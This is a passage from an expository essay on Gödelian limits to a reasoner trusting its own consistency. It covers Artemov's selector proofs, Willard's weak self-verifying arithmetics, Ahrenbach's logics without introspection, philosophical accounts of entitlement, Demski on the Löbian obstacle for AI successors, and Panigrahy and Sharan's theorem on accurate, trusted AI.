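A reasoner that believes it is inconsistent can carry out even the more demanding construction. PA + ¬Con(PA) has PA's language and all of PA's axioms, so a reasoner using it can follow steps 1 to 4 for its own derivations. It then proves "for every n, I can prove that n does not code a contradiction in my theory". It also proves that some n codes one. These two theorems don't conflict, because this reasoner believes that it can prove everything. Artemov could reject its argument on the grounds that one of its axioms is false. But then the construction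 supports consistency only for someone who already accepts that the axioms are true, and that person can infer consistency directly.

Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). To see why a selector proof yields this implication, suppose PA proves that, for every n, it can prove that n does not code a contradiction in W. If some n did code one, PA could also prove that by calculation, so PA would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, W is too.

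When W is PA, the corresponding statement is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". This is why a selector proof can exist where a proof of Con(PA) can't. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). The corresponding statement would then be "if PA is consistent, then PA + Con(PA) is consistent", which would let PA + Con(PA) prove its own consistency.

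Logicians had raised related doubts in 2019, on the mailing list where Solovay posted his example. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* grants that a selector proof takes more than proving every instance. Every odd number above 5 is apparently the sum of three primes, so PA proves each instance, but this gives no reason to think that PA can prove that it proves them all. The notes still call Artemov's notion "very weak" and compare it with Rosser consistency, under which a proof counts only if no proof with a smaller code number refutes its conclusion. PA has a short refutation of 0 = 1, so no later proof of 0 = 1 counts, and PA only has to check the finitely many earlier proofs. In *Forward*, a message to the same list, Chow (2019) recalled being unconvinced by Michael Detlefsen's much earlier argument for a similar conclusion, which used Rosser's idea.

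Artemov thinks his result removes a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. An agent that receives finished proofs can check them one at a time. But an agent choosing a successor has to rely on proofs that don't exist yet, and selector proofs give PA no new theorems that would help.

### Reasoners with less arithmetic

Willard keeps the single consistency sentence as an axiom that also covers itself, and weakens the arithmetic. In PA, a version of Gödel's diagonal argument would derive a contradiction from this axiom. The argument converts one proof into a longer one with a much larger code number, so it works only if the theory can prove that such large numbers exist.

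Repeated multiplication produces large numbers much faster than repeated addition. Starting from 2, adding the number to itself ten times in succession, doubling it each time, gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits. Multiplying it by itself at each of ten steps gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025. A short proof that uses multiplication can therefore establish that there are numbers with far more digits than the proof has symbols, including codes of proofs longer than itself. A theory without multiplication may be unable to prove the existence of the numbers that the diagonal argument needs.

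How much arithmetic has to go depends on which proofs the consistency axiom covers, as Willard explains:

- If it covers ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens, a natural system can't even assume that every number has a next number. Solovay derived this limit from work by Pudlák and others.
- If it covers only *semantic tableaux*, some systems can assume that every number has a next number and that any two numbers have a sum. But natural systems that also assume that any two numbers have a product can't have such an axiom. (A tableau proof breaks sentences into their parts in search of a contradiction, and doesn't use modus ponens.)

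A system without the axiom about products can still express "x times y is z" and reason about it. It can check that a lock 30 metres long and 5 metres wide has an area of 150 square metres. But it can't prove that every length and width have a product.

The loss of modus ponens is a more serious problem. If the reasoner stores "if the sensor works, the lower gate is shut" and "the sensor works" as theorems and combines them later, it can't safely assume that its consistency axiom covers the result. That axiom covers only tableau proofs that start from the system's axioms. To logicians working outside the system, this restriction doesn't matter, because they can convert any ordinary proof of a contradiction into a tableau proof of one. But the converted proof can be enormously longer, and Willard's systems are too weak to prove that it always exists.

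A reasoner can also keep a limited belief in its own consistency by restricting that belief to part of the number line. A *definable cut* is a property that the theory proves to hold of 0, of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, and of every number below one that has it. Every ordinary number then has the property, but a theory weaker than PA may be unable to prove that all numbers do. Pudlák showed that essentially every theory with finitely many axioms can prove, for some cut, that no number in the cut codes a tableau proof of a contradiction. No consistent theory that extends Robinson arithmetic can prove the same about ordinary proofs for any cut.

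Willard's systems show that believing in one's own consistency doesn't always lead to inconsistency. A reasoner can therefore bet on its consistency coherently, but the systems don't show that the bet is justified. The reasoner assumes its consistency as an axiom, and the evidence that this axiom is safe comes from Willard's proofs, which use stronger mathematics than his systems contain.

### An agent that doesn't know what it believes

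Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes the laws of belief instead. Let Kp mean "I know p" and Bp mean "I believe p". The standard logic of belief assumes that an agent never believes both p and ¬p. It also assumes positive introspection, Bp → BBp, which has the same form as the derivability condition P3. Ahrenbach points out that if the agent can also form self-referential sentences, its beliefs obey Löb's theorem, so believing in its own consistency makes it inconsistent, as happened to Smullyan's visitor. The standard logics of knowledge have a similar problem.

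His remedy is to give up introspection:

| Law | Meaning | In Ahrenbach's logic |
|---|---|---|
| B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq), and the same for K | I combine my beliefs, and my knowledge | Kept |
| From a theorem p, infer Kp | I know every theorem | Kept |
| Kp → p | What I know is true | Kept |
| Kp → Bp | I believe what I know | Kept |
| Bp → ¬B¬p | I never believe both p and ¬p | Kept |
| Bp → BBp and Kp → KKp | I am aware of what I believe and know | Dropped |
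| ¬Bp → B¬Bp and ¬Kp → K¬Kp | I am aware of what I don't believe or know | Dropped |
| Bp → ¬B¬Kp | If I believe p, I don't believe that I don't know it | Added |

Ahrenbach calls the last law Reasonable Belief. He also considers a weaker law, Supported Belief (Bp → ¬K¬Kp), which says only that an agent who believes p doesn't *know* that it doesn't know p. He rejects the stronger law Bp → BKp as overconfident. Since the agent believes whatever it knows, that law would bring back positive introspection.

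The resulting agent can believe that its beliefs are consistent without Löb's theorem making them inconsistent. But dropping introspection doesn't protect its knowledge from self-reference. If the logic has a theorem k ↔ ¬Kk, "k is true if and only if I don't know it", then the contradiction that kept Marchal's machine from having a single formula for its own knowledge arises here too. Deriving it requires only two laws, both of which Ahrenbach keeps: what I know is true, and I know every theorem.

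Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must handle self-referential sentences, so by his own standard the knowledge half of his logic fails. Saving that half would require excluding such sentences, as in Carlson's machine, where the diagonal lemma doesn't apply to K.

The belief half, by contrast, is consistent with the corresponding sentence b ↔ ¬Bb. In a diagram with two worlds, each with a single arrow that points to the other, and with b true at only one of them, the equivalence and the laws for B alone hold at both worlds.

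Even so, the reasoner at the lock can't use this logic. It has positive introspection because it can check its own proofs, and adopting a different axiom wouldn't remove that ability. Ahrenbach's logic describes an agent that may believe something without believing that it does. This is plausible for people, but such an agent is confident in its own consistency partly because it knows less about itself.

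### Warrant without proof

Another response is that trust in one's own reasoning never needed a proof. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls a warrant of this kind an *entitlement*. Every inquiry presupposes something. Roughly, Wright holds that an inquirer is entitled to trust a presupposition if there is no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The consistency of one's own basic reasoning fits this description well, because any argument for it would have to use that reasoning.

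This is justification in a wider sense than a proof in T, and it is easy to obtain. Frege may well have been entitled to trust his system before Russell found the contradiction in it. An entitlement can therefore make a reasoner blameless without making its theory any more likely to be consistent. It also doesn't determine how much the reasoner should stake. Wright allows a further kind of entitlement when trust is the dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as distrust whatever the facts are. Trust isn't dominant at the lock, because an agent that distrusts its proofs can keep the gate shut and avoid a flood.

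Other philosophers start from what it means to accept a theory. According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, anyone who accepts a theory such as PA is thereby committed to its consistency and soundness, even though these don't follow from its axioms. It would be odd to assert every theorem of PA and then refuse to agree that its theorems are true. The thesis also explains what is wrong with a reasoner that accepts PA + ¬Con(PA), since that reasoner is committed to the consistency of a theory that proves its own inconsistency.

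Walter Dean has objected that some people treat a theory as the limit of what they accept. On one well-known account, for example, finitists accept every theorem of a certain weak arithmetic, but the statement that all its theorems are true goes beyond finitism. Even when accepting a theory does commit someone to its soundness, that commitment isn't a justification, because someone with poor reasons for accepting the theory has equally poor reasons for accepting that it is sound.

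One can also treat consistency as a commitment to act in a certain way, such as giving up an axiom if a contradiction appears. A reasoner can keep this commitment without proving or even believing anything about its consistency, provided it can change its axioms, which Smullyan's visitor couldn't. The commitment doesn't protect against a theory that is consistent but wrong. The reasoner with the axiom "the lower gate is shut" could go forever without finding a contradiction, even if the gate was open.

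### Acting on a logic and endorsing it

A 2021 online post applied a similar idea to the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons in a logic L can't prove that L is sound, but the post held that it must believe it is, or it would have no reason to apply L to anything. This belief is about how the formulas of L correspond to the world, so it lies outside L, and Löb's theorem doesn't affect it. An agent with this belief can trust any proof in L, whoever found it, so it can delegate reasoning to others. The post claimed that this dissolves the obstacle without changing how the agent reasons.

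Demski asked what such an agent would do differently. If the belief outside L doesn't affect its decisions, the agent still faces the same obstacle. If the belief does affect them, we can add it to L as an axiom and call the enlarged logic L′. The agent can then trust a subordinate that reasons in L. But the agent itself reasons in L′, so it still can't trust a copy of itself.

To locate the disagreement, he separated the logic an agent *acts on* from the logic it *endorses* on reflection. An agent can act on a logic L without endorsing L, just as someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how it works. A simple proof-based agent always does this, because by Löb's theorem it can endorse only something weaker than the logic it acts on. In these terms, the obstacle is that an agent can act on its own reasoning without endorsing it, but another agent must endorse that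 reasoning before relying on it.

The post's author replied that trust shouldn't require so much. If a subordinate hands over only valid proofs in L, it doesn't matter what else the subordinate assumes, even if it holds an inconsistent extension of L. This is correct for an assistant whose finished proofs the agent can check. Demski pointed out that Löb's theorem never prevented an agent from accepting a proof it had already seen. The difficulty is with chains of reasoning the agent can't foresee, and a successor built to act on its own will produce many of these.

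Demski accepted one version of the proposal as legitimate, in which logic is only a tool and some other part of the agent, perhaps a learning system, decides when to use it. The agent would then rely on its proofs because doing so had worked, much as people do. But this version gives up the aim of using logic to describe how the agent makes decisions, and it leaves open how the learning system should come to trust itself.

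### When other people trust the system

An agent that can't establish its own reliability may still have users who take it for granted. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), derive a limit from this. They consider AI systems that may either answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

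- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses. The main proof uses the task of deciding whether a program always finishes. For any system A, they construct a program G that takes as input another program P and a record of a run of A. G checks whether the record is a genuine run of A on P in which A concluded that P always finishes. If so, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's result. Otherwise G stops at once.

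If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P finishes. But if A concluded that G always finishes, then G, given the record of that run, would have to run itself on the same input and return a result different from its own. It can't do this and finish, so A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore has to abstain on G, but people who trust A can prove in a few lines that G always finishes.

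The few-line argument assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, it proves only "if A is accurate, G always finishes", which A may be able to prove too. Similarly, in Lucas's argument, the human and the machine can both prove Con → G, where G is instead Gödel's sentence. Unlike Lucas, Panigrahy and Sharan state the assumption openly, and they don't claim that humans are superior to every machine. But if a "provably correct" solution couldn't rest on an unproved assumption about A, trusting A would not by itself give anyone a solution that A lacks.

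The theorem has more force when somebody has proved that A is accurate. For example, ZFC proves that PA is sound, so a person using ZFC could have such a proof for a system that reasons only in PA. That person's advantage comes from stronger axioms. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that adding those axioms to A would produce a new system with its own version of G.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also strict, since failing a single problem disqualifies a system that solves all the others. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that looser definitions might allow all three properties together, but they also extend it in two directions. One version replaces perfect accuracy with *calibration*, which requires the probability a system gives that a program will halt to be right to within 0.25. A calibrated system that always finishes must abstain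 on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99.

The other version concerns limited time. For any time limit, we can write a program that asks A whether the program will halt within the limit, and halts if A answers that it won't. There is a short proof, assuming A is accurate, that the program won't halt in time. But A itself must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly the whole time limit.

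These proofs don't require the one who trusts A to be human. A second machine that assumed A's accuracy could solve the problem about G in the same few lines, and a person whose reasoning could be written out as a program would have a G of their own. The theorem therefore distinguishes between a reasoner and whoever trusts it, whether human or machine. Likewise, in Alexander's groups of machines, each machine can know that the ones below it are truthful but can't know this about itself.
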